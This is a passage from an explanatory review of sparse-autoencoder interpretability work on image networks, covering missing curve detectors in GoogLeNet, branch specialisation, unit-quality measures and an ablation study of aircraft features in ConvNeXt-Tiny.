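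Some of this difference probably comes from the size of the change. If a pattern raises each of 100 channels by 1, its length is √100, or 10, so removing it changes the layer ten times as much as removing one of those channels. The measured drop in the logit doesn't correct for this. Random mixtures that removed an equal amount of activity would have been a useful control.

Removing a mixture can also damage other features if their directions overlap. In the case of three features in two channels, removing the ear direction lowers the reading for a lone car front from 1 to 0.75, and the reading for a lone wheel by the same amount. A larger drop in the logit may therefore include damage to features other than the one shown in the mixture's top images.

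### Missing curves in GoogLeNet

Sparse autoencoders can extract features from a whole layer instead of starting from one channel's top images. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to five early layers of GoogLeNet, where Cammarata and colleagues had studied curve detectors. Each curve detector is a channel that responds most strongly to curves at a particular angle, but some angles had no such channel.

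The autoencoders learned units for several of the missing angles. Gorton tested the units with artificial curves of many angles and sizes, which is better evidence than top photographs alone. The layer evidently represented curves at those angles through combinations of channels, so a list of its single-channel curve detectors missed them.

Another channel responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three units, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. When Gorton retrained the autoencoder with a heavier penalty on activity, the unit that responded to both angles weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits the idea that the channel mixes two features, but it also means the features a researcher finds depend partly on the penalty. Gorton describes the work as an early report of examples and did not measure how often such splits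 succeed.

GoogLeNet's layers also allow a rough check on how widely a feature is spread, because each layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In one early layer, the feature most concentrated in the branch with 5-by-5 filters had about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features. Many others seemed to be spread across branches, and in a much later layer most were.

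*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to five later layers, using an autoencoder that allows exactly 32 active units at a time. Features for animals in particular poses or positions tended to rely on the 5-by-5 branch, and colour features tended to rely on a branch with 1-by-1 filters.

However, the case for specialisation is weaker than it looks. Bozoukov counts a feature as specialised when about 40 per cent of its length lies in the 5-by-5 branch, which has 64 of that layer's 512 channels. A feature spread evenly over all 512 would have √(64/512), or about 35 per cent, of its length there. Even a strongly specialised feature might use all 64 channels of the branch, so concentration in one branch doesn't show that a feature is localised in one channel.

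### How far to trust the new units

An autoencoder's units are estimates, and they can be wrong even when the reconstruction is excellent. Shi and colleagues describe two common errors, mostly from work on language models. One feature may split into several units, or a general unit may fail to respond where a more specific one is active. For example, a dog unit may not respond to poodles because a poodle unit responds instead. The dog unit's top images would still all show dogs, so finding the error would require checking its response to every dog photograph.

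Measures of how clear the units are also disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on vision transformers, using 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection. The reconstructions captured at least 89 per cent of the variance. But when a language model predicted each unit's responses from a description of its top images, the average correlation with the actual responses was never above 0.44. This correlation showed no clear relationship with the MonoSemanticity score, which is based on how similar the activating images are.

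Some of the poor results may be due to weak training for sparsity. In one of the three kinds of autoencoder, about half of all units were active at a time, which is not sparse. The kind with under 1 per cent of units active had the highest prediction scores on ImageNet photographs for two of the three transformers. The study therefore gives more reason to avoid relying on one measure than to reject sparse autoencoders in general.

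Recent work on convolutional networks often puts the new units to practical use. *SALVE* (2025), for example, trains an autoencoder on the last pooled layer of a ResNet-18, identifies units that are consistently active for one class, and uses them to guide changes to the network's weights. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon and Klindt, 2025) uses the new units to compare networks. Two networks can look less alike than they are if they represent the same features but mix them differently in their units. In small artificial networks, replacing the original units with those of a sparse autoencoder typically raised the measured similarity.

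### Landing gear, windows and wings

A clear feature may still have little effect on the network's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) tested this in ConvNeXt-Tiny. After further training, the network sorted photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. An autoencoder turned the 768 channels of the network's last stage into 8,192 features and captured 99.8 per cent of the variance.

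The study covered eight hand-picked features, including ones for landing gear, passenger windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None was perfectly specific. For instance, the feature for the rear landing gear of a Boeing 737 also responded to the area around the engines. For each feature, the tests used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

One kind of test blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was active, or a random part of the same size. The other set the feature to zero inside the network and passed the reconstructed activations on to the classifier. The figures for this second kind exclude any damage from the reconstruction itself.

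| Change | Average drop in the correct class's logit | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature everywhere in the image | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature everywhere in the image | 0.000 | 0% |

The classifier relied on the regions that the features pointed to, since blurring them did about four times as much damage as blurring random ones. Yet removing a feature itself had almost no effect. The largest average drop among the eight features was 0.237, for a feature of the Boeing 747's wings and engines.

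Blurring a region removes every feature in it, not just the selected one. If the effects of features added up, about 35 features like these would account for the difference between the two blurs. The study concludes that the evidence for an aircraft's family is spread over many features and places in the image.

The autoencoder may have contributed to this by splitting features. Its penalty was averaged over all 8,192 units, so each active unit added very little to it, and training only weakly favoured using one landing-gear unit over ten similar ones. Removing all the units with similar directions together would help distinguish many real features from fragments of one. Eight hand-picked features in one network are also too few to establish how common the pattern is.

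### A spread feature and a spread decision

The number of features a network uses to recognise an aircraft is separate from the number of channels that carry each feature, so the aircraft result is not evidence that features are spread over channels. A network could recognise a Boeing 747 by adding up the outputs of 33 channels, each of which detects one part, such as the landing gear, windows or engines. Each feature would be localised in one channel, but no single feature would decide the answer. Another network could recognise the same aircraft by its upper deck alone, and carry that one feature as a pattern over 100 channels.

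Removing one channel would have little effect in either network. Removing the feature's whole direction would tell them apart:

| Feature carried by | Decision depends on | Effect of removing one channel | Effect of removing the feature's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | One feature | Large | Large |
| 100 channels | One feature | Small | Large |
| One channel | Many features | Small | Small |
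| 100 channels | Many features | Small | Small |

The table assumes that the direction is correct and that no other channels hold a copy of the feature. The aircraft study removed directions, so its small effects fit either of the last two rows. These effects are evidence that the decision is spread over multiple features, but they don't show how many of the 768 channels carry the landing-gear feature.

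Ranking images can distinguish those two rows. A researcher can rank images by the feature's direction, then leave out the channel with the largest weight and rank them again. The order will hardly change if 100 channels contribute equally and rise and fall together, but it will change a lot if one channel supplies nearly the whole score. The researcher should also rank the images by each channel alone, because 100 copies of a landing-gear channel would pass the first test as well as a distributed code would. Every copy's top images would show landing gear, whereas most channels in a distributed code would have other things among their top images.

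Rankings can't show how much the network's output depends on a feature, because a channel's activity can be a poor guide to its influence. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in ResNet-50, the channels' contributions to the output are more consistently sparse than their activations. A feature may therefore be active in many channels while the output depends on only a few of them.
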